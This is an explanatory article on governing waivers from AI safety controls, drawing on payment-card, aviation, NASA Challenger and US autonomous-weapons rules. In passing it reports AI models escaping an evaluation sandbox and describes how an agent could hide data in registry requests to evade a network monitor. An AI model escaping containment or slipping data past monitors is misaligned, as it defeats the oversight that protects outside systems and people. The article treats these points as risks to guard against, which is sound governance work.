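# Waivers from AI safety controls: substitute measures, time limits and higher approval

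## What a waiver is and what it must record

A waiver from an AI safety control is a recorded decision that a named control need not apply to a named AI system, within a stated scope and period. Organisations that build or use AI work under rules, set by governments or by the organisations themselves, about which networks a system can reach, what it may produce and which of its actions need a person's consent. Eventually someone has a reason to run a system without one of these protections. For example, a team that wants to measure how much a model could help an attacker learns little if the model's filters block its questions. The organisation may then grant an exception, usually with a substitute measure, an end date and the approval of someone outside the team that asked. "Exception" is the general word for any such permission, and a waiver is one kind.

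Other fields use waivers too. Information security offices in companies and universities publish forms for them, and quality managers have their own terms for goods that fall short of specification. AI developers have published much less about how they handle waiver requests internally, so the clearest examples of a waiver record come from those fields.

### Safety controls

A safety control is a measure that an organisation's rules require in order to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. One example is network isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post by the developer of the Claude models, makes it the default for tests of a model's hacking ability. The model runs in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's programming interface, and the testers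 verify the configuration before every evaluation.

Output classifiers are programs that scan what a model produces, and often what users send it, and block prohibited material. Anthropic's released models come with classifiers that stop malware development, among other things, in real time.

A third control is human approval of actions. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company governs Codex, a programming agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools). A sandbox determines where Codex can write and whether it can reach the network, and an approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. A user can approve an action once or for a whole session. In a mode called Auto-review, a second agent, rather than a human, approves low-risk requests and, if the user has given enough authorisation, some high-risk ones.

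Codex must ask the user for approval before it steps outside its sandbox. A decision that Codex need not ask would be a waiver, but a user who approves a request is following the rule. OpenAI also enforces some requirements through administrators, and users cannot override them, so in a set-up like this a waiver of those requirements would have to come from someone with more authority than the user.

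### Waivers and their neighbours

Suppose a company requires every AI agent under test to run in a sandbox with no internet access. A research team wants to test an agent that repairs faulty software and needs to download code packages from a public registry. If the company gives this agent a written 14-day exemption from the internet block, it has granted a waiver.

An extension gives a team more time to meet a requirement that stays in force. Suppose the company adopted the rule in March and told every team to seal its sandboxes by 1 June, but the research team cannot meet that deadline and gets until 1 July. During June, the agent has the same access it would have under a waiver, so an extension without substitute measures is no safer than a waiver without them.

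Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the controls in place. According to *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it similarly, as the risk left after risk treatment. Even if the team seals its sandbox properly, the agent might find an unknown flaw in the sandbox software and get out, as Anthropic notes OpenAI's models did in one evaluation. A manager who judges that possibility tolerable and lets the test go ahead has not waived anything, because no control is missing. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make such a judgement for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Residual risks are hard even to identify, according to *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a risk framework for AI agents, because they depend so much on the particular system. It lists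 some common ones, including that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones and that two or more capabilities may interact to create a risk.

In practice, one request often involves both decisions. *Security Policy Exception and Risk Acceptance*, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, provides for risk acceptance when substitute measures cannot provide equivalent protection. The requester is then asking the university both to waive the control and to accept less protection than the control gave.

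Suppose the company's rule covers only agents "under test" and the team connects its agent to the internet for a demonstration to visitors. The team needs no waiver because the rule does not cover demonstrations. This is a scope gap, and the agent is no less dangerous because of it. The company could also rewrite the rule so that every sandbox may access the registry. A rule change applies to everyone and has no end date, which makes it tempting to a team that would otherwise have to keep requesting waivers.

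If the team opens the connection without permission, or a wrong setting leaves it open, the company has breached the control, whether or not anyone intended it. Anthropic's post mentions three incidents in which a misconfiguration in an outside tester's environment left the internet open, and a separate test at the UK AI Security Institute in which the model had internet access by design. The model could reach the internet in every case, so an auditor needs a record of the decision to tell deliberate access from a mistake.

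Some real cases fit more than one of these descriptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts a disclosure from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where roughly 50,000 people chatted with its models to give feedback. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. The article describes no decision to exempt the platforms, so on this account there was no waiver, and nobody had weighed a substitute or set an end date. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", which points to a scope gap in the risk assessment, but the misapplied flag looks more like a breach. The distinction matters because a scope gap calls for a wider rule, while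 a breach calls for better enforcement.

### Koch's five decisions

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, September 2026) covers AI agents that produce software, firmware and circuit-board designs. It proposes rules for the checkpoint, or gate, where their work moves to its next stage, for example from draft to release. Under these rules, every mandatory item still unresolved at the gate needs a current, authenticated exception that covers it. Koch draws the most detailed published distinctions, separating five decisions that the sandbox example can illustrate.

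| Decision | Effect, according to Koch | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Suspends a criterion for a bounded scope and time | The sandbox need not have the internet block for 14 days |
| Concession | Accepts a known nonconformity in a specific case | An inspector finds one open port, and the company accepts this sandbox as it is for this test |
| Dispensation | Changes the timing of an obligation, not its substance | The team may seal the sandbox by 1 July instead of 1 June |
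| Residual-risk acceptance | Accepts the consequence without treating a failed check as a pass | A manager accepts that the agent might escape, and the failed inspection stays on record as failed |
| Deferral | Leaves the matter unresolved and permits no progress | The question goes to next month's meeting and the agent does not run |

Most people would call Koch's dispensation an extension. *Concession*, a glossary page from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces the definition in ISO 9000:2015, the international vocabulary of quality management: permission to use or release a product or service that does not conform to requirements, generally for a limited quantity or period and a specific use. The same glossary defines a *deviation permit* as permission to depart from the requirement before anyone makes the product. A waiver granted before a test is more like a deviation permit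 than a concession, because nobody has yet built or inspected anything that fails.

The meanings of these words vary across fields, and "deferral" varies the most. For Koch, a deferral permits nothing. But in the software described in ServiceNow's *Request exception form fields for policy exceptions* (2025), a known vulnerability has the status "Deferred" while an exception is in force. A reader who applied that meaning to Koch would mistake a refusal for permission.

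Koch also requires the gate to record the outcome as "waived", never as "pass", because a later reviewer would otherwise believe that someone had tested the sandbox. Koch further bars a team from changing the criteria after a failed check in the same cycle, since the team could otherwise relax the rule it had just failed. A new rule may apply only to future work. A few items, such as the integrity of the record itself, are non-waivable controls, which nobody in the organisation may set aside.

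The scheme is one author's proposal for engineering products, and applying it to AI safety controls goes beyond the paper. Koch's reference software shows that a computer can encode and test the distinctions, but Koch acknowledges that this does not establish that they reduce defects in real use.

### The parts of a waiver record

Published exception forms overlap a good deal, and together they cover most of what a waiver record needs. The record should first identify the control being waived. UCSB asks for the applicable section of the policy and denies requests that lack the required information. The record should then identify the system. Texas A&M requires the network name of each machine. Koch goes further, tying each decision to a digital fingerprint of the exact version under review, so the permission does not cover an altered version. This seems the right level of strictness for AI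 systems, because a new model behind the same product name may behave quite differently.

The reason should cover the purpose of the exception and, as at Texas A&M, the impact if the approver refuses. An honest account of that impact often shows whether the exception is necessary or just convenient. The risk assessment in the Louisiana Office of Technology Services' *Request for Policy Exception Form* has separate lines for the agency itself, other agencies, users and systems. This is useful because the people who bear a risk are often outside the office that wants to take it.

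A compensating control is a substitute measure required while the normal control is missing. NIST's glossary entry *compensating controls* sets a demanding standard of "equivalent or comparable protection". Under GitLab's public *Security and Technology Policy Exception Process*, for example, the software company may require audit logs and a review of user activity for administrator rights on a financially significant system. Such logs let the company discover misuse but do not prevent it. Whether detection is "comparable" to prevention depends on how quickly someone reads the logs and how much damage a single action can do.

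The record must also name an owner, who answers for the system and its substitute measures while the waiver lasts, and an approver. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) argues that an AI agent may carry out the work, but the power to accept or reject residual risk must stay with an identifiable person or institutional role. Louisiana's form has separate signature lines for the data owner, the agency's executive director and the chief information security officer.

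The expiry is a date, and it works best when it takes effect automatically. In ServiceNow's product, the vulnerability returns from "Deferred" to "Open" on the "valid until" date. Revocation conditions are events that end the exception sooner, and they are easy to leave out. GitLab's procedure, for example, provides for a review as the expiry date approaches but has no rule for an earlier end. The exit plan states how the system will comply with the rule again. UCSB asks for a long-term mitigation plan, and Weber State University's *Policy Exception* describes exceptions as temporary help until the unit can comply. Without such a plan, the holder of the exception will most likely request another when it expires.

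### An invented case: 14 days without one network restriction

This case is invented. The company from the earlier example has several network restrictions on its sandboxes, including blocks on outbound internet traffic and on connections to internal systems. On 1 June the research team's lead asks to have the outbound block lifted for 14 days. The team first drafts a request for open internet access, then narrows it after a security engineer points out that the agent needs only one registry.

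| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control | Testing rules, section 4.2: no outbound internet traffic from sandboxes |
| System | Repair agent, version 3, in sandbox 12 |
| Reason | The agent must download packages; a refusal would delay the test by a month |
| Risk assessment | The agent could attack outside systems, leak code or install a malicious package |
| Compensating controls | A proxy that permits only downloads from one registry; a monitor that halts the run at any other connection attempt; an engineer on duty; no passwords or keys in the sandbox |
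| Owner | Research team lead |
| Approver | Head of security, with ratification by the chief risk officer within 72 hours of the start |
| Expiry | 22 June, 09:00, after a start on 8 June, 09:00 |
| Conditions for revocation | A connection outside the registry, a failure of the monitor or a new version of the agent |
| Exit plan | A local copy of the registry inside the sandbox by 19 June |

The head of security approves the request on 5 June. The substitutes do not quite match the block, since an agent could hide small amounts of data in the addresses it requests from the registry. The head of security accepts this residual risk in writing. Older industries have worked on how to calculate how far several weaker measures add up to one strong one. Anthropic faces a similar question when a hacking test of an unreleased model needs the internet. It works with the outside evaluator to determine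 whether they can reliably detect and halt runs in which the model leaves its declared scope.

The team lead could not have signed in the head of security's place. The lead gains the finished test, while much of the possible harm would fall on the registry and its other users, so even an honest lead might underrate the risk. Koch grades reviewers by independence, from an agent that checks its own work up to a separate organisation. The grade that fits this waiver is "authority-separated", meaning that the reviewer is an authenticated person who cannot modify the object under review, the policy or the criteria. A second AI model with a different prompt does not qualify. Weber State describes this independence more simply as "an external set of eyes".

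A separate approver knows less about the agent than the team does and may approve requests too easily. Anthropic found that human reviewers had in some cases dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. GitLab addresses this weakness by requiring several reviews. The requester's department or the policy's maintainers approve first, the compliance team checks for legal and regulatory consequences, and the policy's owner then weighs the substitute measures and decides.

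Ratification is a higher authority's confirmation of an exception, sometimes given after the exception has begun. Without it, the exception ends. In the invented company, the security team sets the proxy to close at 09:00 on 11 June, so that if the chief risk officer doesn't respond, the effect is the same as a refusal. The chief risk officer confirms the waiver on 10 June, and the security team moves the closing time to 22 June.

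Had the chief risk officer refused, the waiver would have ended on 10 June. The security team would have stopped the agent, restored the block and searched the logs of the first two days for harm. The team's earlier runs would not have been a breach, because a valid approval covered them, but any later run would have been. The refusal would have stayed in the record with its reasons. But no one could have recalled data that had already left the sandbox. Ratification after the start lets the higher authority decide how long an exception lasts, but not whether it begins. The company should require the senior signature before the waiver starts if the control's absence could do irreversible damage within hours.

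GitLab lets the business appeal a decision. Its legal department writes an opinion on the risks of granting the exception, and the chief executive and chief financial officer decide. Both answer for the company's commercial results as well as its safety, so they need to give the legal opinion considerable weight.

The proxy closes automatically at 09:00 on 22 June. The team has finished most of its runs, but the local copy of the registry is late and the lead would like four more days. That requires a renewal, which is a new decision to continue an exception past its expiry date. GitLab calls this an extension and also requires a new request and a new approval. The lead must explain why the exit plan failed, and the agent stays offline until the head of security approves the new request.

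## Rules and failures in older industries

Older industries already have rules for operating with a protection missing. The payment card industry has the clearest tests for substitute measures, and aviation has the clearest time limits. NASA, the US space agency, has focused mostly on who may approve a waiver, largely because it lost two space shuttles after officials accepted known defects.

### Substitute measures for card payments

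The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to businesses that handle payment card data. A business may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint stops it from meeting a requirement as written. This constraint is often an old system that nobody can update, according to the Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*.

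A business that could comply but would rather reach the same goal in its own way must use a separate route, the "customized approach". The business designs its own control, analyses the risk and tests the result, and an assessor then devises further tests. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach*, from June 2026, recommends this route only for organisations with strong risk management. Because there are two routes, a business has to say whether it cannot comply or prefers not to, which exception requests often leave unclear.

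A compensating control must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence, a test close to the "same level of assurance" in Anthropic's policy. The council illustrates intent with administrators' passwords, which must be encrypted in transit so that an eavesdropper can't read them. A business that can't encrypt them might instead propose complex passwords and a lockout after several wrong guesses. Those measures make passwords harder to guess but don't stop an eavesdropper from reading them, so they don't meet the requirement's intent.

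The offer would fail anyway, because the business must already follow those password rules and a compensating control must go "above and beyond" existing requirements. Without that test, a business could drop one control, cite another that it already had to run, and end up less protected. A measure that the standard requires elsewhere, but not for the item in question, can count, as can a combination of old and new measures. For example, if a supplier has not yet released a fix for a flaw that attackers can reach over the network, the business might separate that part of the network, admit only the devices that need access and monitor all traffic to the flawed interface.

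The substitute must also address any additional risk that the departure creates, and it can't be applied retroactively. A business that skipped a required task two quarters ago was in breach, and can't undo that by claiming now that some other measure made up for it. For businesses under extra scrutiny, the standard sets out the steps to take after a critical control fails: restoring it, recording when the failure began and ended, finding the cause, and dealing with any security problem that arose in between. This is more useful than a backdated waiver because someone has to look for damage.

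An assessor re-examines every compensating control at each annual assessment, and the business must keep it effective between assessments. The PCI Security Standards Council provides a worksheet for the business to explain how it tested the control and how it will maintain it. The Council reaffirmed in its 2026 guidance that an assessor who helped design a control may not assess it.

These rules still leave a lot to judgement because they don't define "similar" numerically. Two assessors could disagree about the same substitute, and the business usually chooses and pays its assessor. A yearly review also looks too slow for AI agents, since a developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

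### Repair deadlines for aircraft

An airliner may legally take off with some of its equipment broken if its minimum equipment list (MEL) allows it. The list gives the items that may be out of order, the conditions for flying without them and the time allowed for repair. For example, an aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions does not need working de-icing equipment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the system in its advisory circular *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023).

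The FAA approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and each airline derives its own list from it. The airline's list may be stricter than the master list but not looser. Any item that affects airworthiness must work if it is not on the list. Wings and engines are not on it, so in effect the requirement that they work cannot be waived.

The conditions must be specific. The FAA will not approve an entry that allows an item to be broken "provided procedures do not require its use". It would accept one that lets an aircraft fly with broken distance-measuring equipment as long as the aircraft stays below about 24,000 feet. Other entries require a mechanic to secure the broken part before the flight, or the crew to follow a different procedure. These conditions are compensating controls, though they are not called that. An airline that ignores a condition loses permission to fly with the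 broken item, and the aircraft is no longer airworthy.

Every item taken from the master list has a repair category.

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Extension on the airline's own authority |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list specifies for the item | None |
| B | 3 calendar days | Once, by up to 3 days |
| C | 10 calendar days | Once, by up to 10 days |
| D | 120 calendar days | None |

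The day a fault is discovered does not count toward the repair deadline. If a crew records a category B fault at 10:00 on 26 January, the airline has until the end of 29 January to repair it, which is 86 hours rather than 72.

The airline should tell the FAA within 24 hours of granting itself an extension, and the FAA can take the privilege away if the airline abuses it. The airline needs the FAA's agreement for any further time, and for any extra time in category A or D. As in ServiceNow's software, a "deferral" in aviation is a permission, in this case to fly the aircraft with the fault, and an "extension" is a renewal of that permission.

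British rules are similar but have different safeguards. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list* also allows a single extension for category D, so a fault could remain for 240 days. But the airline may extend a deadline only if events beyond its control prevented the repair, and it needs a plan to finish the work at the earliest opportunity. Under the CAA's *AMC1 ORO.MLR.105(f) Minimum equipment list*, staff who authorise extensions should be trained and listed by name, and the airline should normally explain each extension to the regulator within a month.

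A category B extension lasts three days at most, so a regulator that is told within a month could hear about it weeks after the repair. The American notice period gives the regulator a better chance to intervene, while the British conditions make it harder for an airline to use extensions instead of stocking spare parts.

The FAA also expects a supervisor to review why any repair was delayed, when the repair is expected and how many deferred items each aircraft has. The number matters because a broken part in one system can affect another. When an airline asks to fly without an item that nobody has yet evaluated, the FAA asks about the "next most critical failure", or what would happen if something else broke too. The same question would be useful for any waiver request.

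The FAA has also needed exceptions to its own policy. It found that its staff and airlines had been misapplying the process for equipment installed after an aircraft's original certification, and that nobody had evaluated some of this equipment for the list. According to the FAA's *N 8900.625*, the agency issued an interim policy deviation in April 2018 and extended it more than once, until November 2019. The deviation lasted about 19 months, far longer than any airline could keep a category B or C fault open on its own authority.

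### The arithmetic of substitutes and renewals

How long a substitute can safely replace a safety control depends on how strong the substitute is. Suppose an AI agent faces 100 harmful attempts a day and its normal control stops 99% of them, so one gets through. If the substitute stops 90%, ten get through each day, and the risk is ten times as high.

To keep the total risk equal to that of 30 normal days, the exposure has to shrink by the same factor:

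30 days × (1% ÷ 10%) = 3 days

In both cases 30 attempts get through, but the totals are equal only if the agent stops after the third day. If the normal control returns and the agent runs for the rest of the month, another 27 attempts get through, for a total of 57. A short waiver therefore limits the added risk but doesn't remove it.

The calculation also treats every successful attempt as equally harmful, but sometimes a single success does all the damage, for instance if an attacker steals the model itself. With one attempt a day, the chance of at least one success is 26% over 30 days under the normal control (1 − 0.99³⁰) and 27% over three days under the substitute (1 − 0.9³), so the trade of 30 days for 3 still roughly works. Thirty days under the substitute would raise the chance to 96%.

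A team can also add a second substitute. If each stops 90% and their failures are independent, only 10% × 10% = 1% gets through both, which restores the original 99% protection.

The filters may not fail independently, though, because two filters trained on the same past attacks will probably miss many of the same new ones. If the second filter misses half of what the first misses, 10% × 50% = 5% gets through. That is five times the normal rate, so 30 days of exposure must shrink to 6.

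Separate tests of the two filters would not reveal the problem. Each filter might miss 100 of 1,000 attempts and score 90%. If 50 attempts get past both, the pair stops only 95%. Testers have to try the second filter on the attempts that got past the first. Substitutes that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. This favours a combination like the payment card council's separated network, restricted access and traffic monitoring, although one administrator's mistake could still disable all three.

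Two waivers can undermine each other in a similar way. One team may switch off filter A because filter B still runs, while another team switches off B because A still runs. Each request looks reasonable alone, but granting both leaves nothing to stop an attempt. Someone has to keep a list of every waiver in force on a system, as airlines do with deferred repairs.

Renewals add exposure even when each one is short. The table continues the example of 100 attempts a day, with a three-day waiver and three-day renewals.

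| Renewals so far | Days without the normal control | Attempts that get through the 90% substitute | Attempts that would have got through the normal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 60 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | 150 | 15 |
| 9 | 30 | 300 | 30 |

By the ninth renewal, the agent has run for a month with ten times the normal risk, although nobody approved more than three days at a time. An approver who looks only at the next three days will find the tenth request as reasonable as the first. The request should therefore show the total exposure since the original waiver began. In the invented sandbox case, the four extra days the research team wanted would have added 29% to the exposure of the first 14. Aviation has a blunter rule, under which an airline must ask the regulator before more than doubling the time for a category B or C repair.

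These percentages are hard to obtain in practice. When the feared event is rare, an organisation may have almost no failures to count, and may mistake a run of uneventful days for proof that the substitute works. NASA made this mistake with the space shuttle's boosters.

### The Challenger waivers

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. In its *Report to the President* (1986), a presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters.

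Each booster was built from steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between them against hot gas. The shuttle programme's rules required most systems to be at least "fail-safe", so that the shuttle could suffer one failure and still end the mission safely. NASA at first classed the joint as redundant because it had a second ring. Tests then showed that the pressure at ignition bent the joint and widened the gap the rings had to seal, so the backup might not seal it. In December 1982 the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, reclassified the joint as one whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle and kill the crew.

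The joint no longer met the fail-safe rule, and NASA headquarters approved a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. The justification cited existing tests and inspections and the success of a similar joint on the Titan rocket. None of this added protection, so the waiver would have failed the payment card council's "above and beyond" test. Some records still described the joint as redundant, and shuttles flew under the waiver for almost three years.

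Hot gas had damaged O-rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. After a launch in April 1985, engineers found worse damage in the joint at one booster's nozzle, where the primary ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded the backup. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, which the Commission described as arising from a safety issue serious enough to justify not launching. But Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, from July 1985 to January 1986.

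The Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch decision had not known about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. No system required every level of management to consider them. Mulloy, who waived the constraint, was also responsible for getting the boosters ready to fly, so he had a direct interest in the launch.

Six safe flights were also weak evidence that the seals would hold. If each launch had a 5% chance of joint failure (an illustrative figure), six launches in a row would still succeed 74% of the time. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, likened the reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe flight as a sign that the next carried less risk.

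The evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, recommended against flying with the joints colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Engineers told the Commission that they had felt obliged to prove the launch unsafe, a reversal of the usual requirement to prove it safe. The cold stiffened both the primary rubber ring and its backup, so the pair never gave as much protection as two independent controls would have.

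### How accepted deviations became normal

The Commission concluded that the waivers appeared to have come at the expense of flight safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research suspecting that managers had broken rules under pressure to launch. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), based on interviews and years of work with NASA's records, she concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules. Waiving a constraint was an established procedure with its own paperwork, and the people involved believed they were managing a known risk responsibly.

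Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance. A shuttle returned with damage that the joint's design had not allowed for. Engineers treated the damage as a warning, investigated it and found an explanation. Their tests suggested that a ring could still seal after losing more material than any flight had burned away, so they recommended accepting the risk. Reviewers agreed and the next shuttle flew. When similar damage appeared again, it fell within what the group had already accepted. People compared each new piece of evidence with the previous decision and gradually gave less weight to the original requirement that gas should never reach the rings.

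Vaughan also described how the organisation's structure kept information from the people who needed it. Each level of review received a shorter summary than the level below, so an official at the top saw a long series of approvals but few of the doubts behind them.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, who studied accidents in complex technology, disputed this account in the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*. He argued that Vaughan had attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. In his view, managers who wanted to launch had overruled engineers who understood the danger, and calling this a shared culture made it sound more innocent than it was. Good evidence supports him. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had warned in a July 1985 memo that a joint failure could cost lives, and the engineers explicitly objected on the evening before the launch.

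Perrow's explanation fits that evening better, but Vaughan's better explains the years before it, when Thiokol's own engineers repeatedly helped to justify flying with damaged seals. If the main problem was power, as Perrow argues, having waivers approved by someone who is not responsible for the schedule would largely solve it. If Vaughan is right, an independent approver could also gradually come to accept unsafe exceptions, unless they check each renewal against the original requirement and review all previous exceptions. An organisation can require both an independent approver and this review at each renewal.

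### Who may approve a waiver at NASA

NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the wing. Foam had struck the shuttle on earlier flights, and NASA had become used to it. The accident board heard Vaughan as a witness and saw strong parallels with *Challenger*. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* page, the board recommended an independent authority responsible for technical requirements "and all waivers to them". NASA then appointed Technical Authorities, specialists in engineering, safety or health who oversee programmes independently of the managers who run them.

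NASA's *Technical Authority Process* states that "an individual cannot grade his or her own work". Some engineers held both kinds of responsibility, and they could not decide on a waiver of a requirement set at their own level of authority unless another Technical Authority without the double role agreed. A rule like this would have stopped Mulloy from waiving the launch constraint on his own. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, from the same period, a project seeking relief from the agency's space flight management rules could attach several requests to a single waiver before a set decision point. After that point, it had to submit each waiver individually to the appropriate authority.

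The current rules for safety and mission assurance are in NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021), which is due to expire in December 2026. The agency's chief of safety and mission assurance holds the authority to grant relief and delegates most of it to the safety Technical Authority for each programme or project. The chief keeps the decision in six areas:

- orbital debris
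- planetary protection, which means preventing biological contamination between worlds
- nuclear flight safety
- the requirements for spacecraft that carry people
- the risk classification of missions
- mishap investigations

NASA's directive does not explain why it reserves some decisions for headquarters, but there are plausible reasons. Debris, contamination and nuclear material can harm people outside the project, and a project has an interest in a lenient classification or a gentle investigation of its own accident. Routine waivers stay with someone close enough to understand the hardware, while headquarters makes the decisions in which a project's judgement is least reliable. Even headquarters cannot waive federal, state or local regulations, so NASA has to apply to the responsible government body for those waivers.

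NASA treats approving a waiver and accepting its risk as separate steps. A software project's manager must formally accept the risk of departing from a requirement, so the manager can't later blame the specialist who approved it. According to an older version of NASA's guidance, a software waiver may also need approval from two Technical Authorities, such as one for engineering and one for safety. Under NASA's general directive, relief from a requirement begins only after the right authorities have approved the request and accepted any increase in risk.

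One NASA centre added a check on the approvers. Its *Waivers and Deviations to Technical Requirements and Standards* (2021) directs staff to send a copy of each waiver to the centre's chief engineer, who verifies that the approval followed the rules. This can catch a signature from the wrong person, but not necessarily a bad technical judgement.

NASA is less strict about time than aviation is. A project must state in its request "when and whether compliance will be achieved", so it can ask for a permanent exception, and the directive sets no maximum period or limit on renewals. NASA calls requests for relief an "expected and accepted part" of setting proper requirements. Expecting them is sensible when a general rule does not suit a particular spacecraft, but if Vaughan is right about *Challenger*, an organisation that expects waivers needs to keep counting them.

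If a waiver increases the risk to human safety, the directive requires the people who will bear that risk, or their official representatives, to formally agree to it. The payment card and aviation rules do not require this. The *Challenger* crew had no such say over the waivers on the booster joint. An AI developer would find the consent requirement harder to apply, because an agent that escapes its sandbox may harm people whom nobody could have asked beforehand.

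## Waivers for autonomous weapons and national security AI, from 2012

The US Department of Defense decides waivers for autonomous weapons at a much higher level than NASA, which leaves most waivers to specialists who work close to the project. Some of these weapons must pass a review by senior officials, and only the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second most senior civilian, can waive it. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and replaced in January 2023 with a longer version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

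### The senior review

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on a ship its operator picked is semi-autonomous, but one that searches for and attacks any ship of a certain class is autonomous, because choosing a general type of target does not count as selecting a target.

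Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding (putting it into operational use). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

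The first review mostly covers design and plans. The officials verify that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will keep each attack within the intended time and area, and will stop or seek operator input if it can't. The design must account for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, the officials look for tests under realistic conditions, trained operators, a completed legal review and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

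Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The department also exempts some defensive weapons that fire at incoming equipment, such as missiles or drones, while an operator watches and can intervene. In 2012 this exemption covered the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, and the 2023 version added uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Neither version exempts autonomous weapons meant to attack people with lethal force.

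The directive does not cover cyber weapons or systems that are not weapons, so it leaves out some military uses of AI. In *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란*, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo cites a Washington Post report from September 2026 that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If people then decided which of those targets to attack, the directive did not require a senior review or a waiver.

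An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the original approval. The developers' own service has to notice this and resubmit the weapon. Koch's rule, which ties each decision to an exact version, would leave less room to decide that an update was minor.

### The waiver in 2012 and 2023

| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
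| Ground for a waiver | "Urgent military operational need" | "Urgent military need" |
| Who may request it | The Under Secretary for Policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Under Secretary for Policy, the under secretary for acquisition, the under secretary for research or the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Who grants it | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Deputy Secretary of Defense |
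| What it can remove | The requirements of the senior review, except the legal review | The requirements of the senior review, with no stated exception |
| Time limit, substitute measures or reporting in the waiver clause | None | None |

The 2023 directive does not define "urgent", so the Deputy Secretary decides what qualifies. Dropping the word "operational" may have allowed waivers in more cases. An operational need suggests that forces already in the field lack something, while a military need could also include catching up with a rival's new weapon. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the new version to changes in the department and the world, and to internal deadlines for reissuing directives.

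The 2012 version lists the three officials who can request a waiver with an "and", which suggests that they had to ask together. The 2023 list uses "or", so one official is enough. A reviewer could therefore ask the Deputy Secretary to bypass two colleagues who object. The Deputy Secretary is not one of the reviewers, but no higher authority has to approve the waiver.

In 2012 the legal review could not be waived, because the waiver clause expressly excluded it. The 2023 clause has no such exclusion, but a different paragraph of the directive still requires the military services to have lawyers review every autonomous weapon. The waiver covers only the senior review and its approvals, so it leaves this duty in place but removes the step in which three senior officials verify that the lawyers have finished.

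A service that obtains a waiver must still test the weapon rigorously and design it for appropriate human judgment, but the senior officials no longer check that it has. The department's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, could catch some of the problems they would have caught, but the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

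The directive may have changed since. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the department, now called the Department of War, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That period ended on 3 September. According to Segye Ilbo, the update was still not public in late September, so the 2023 version was the latest public one. The law firm summary *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* on Mondaq warns that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in warfare.

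The Arms Control Association reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law. This could restrict waivers, because a Deputy Secretary can set aside the department's own directive but can't set aside a statute unless the statute allows it. The draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

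### The 2024 framework and its replacement

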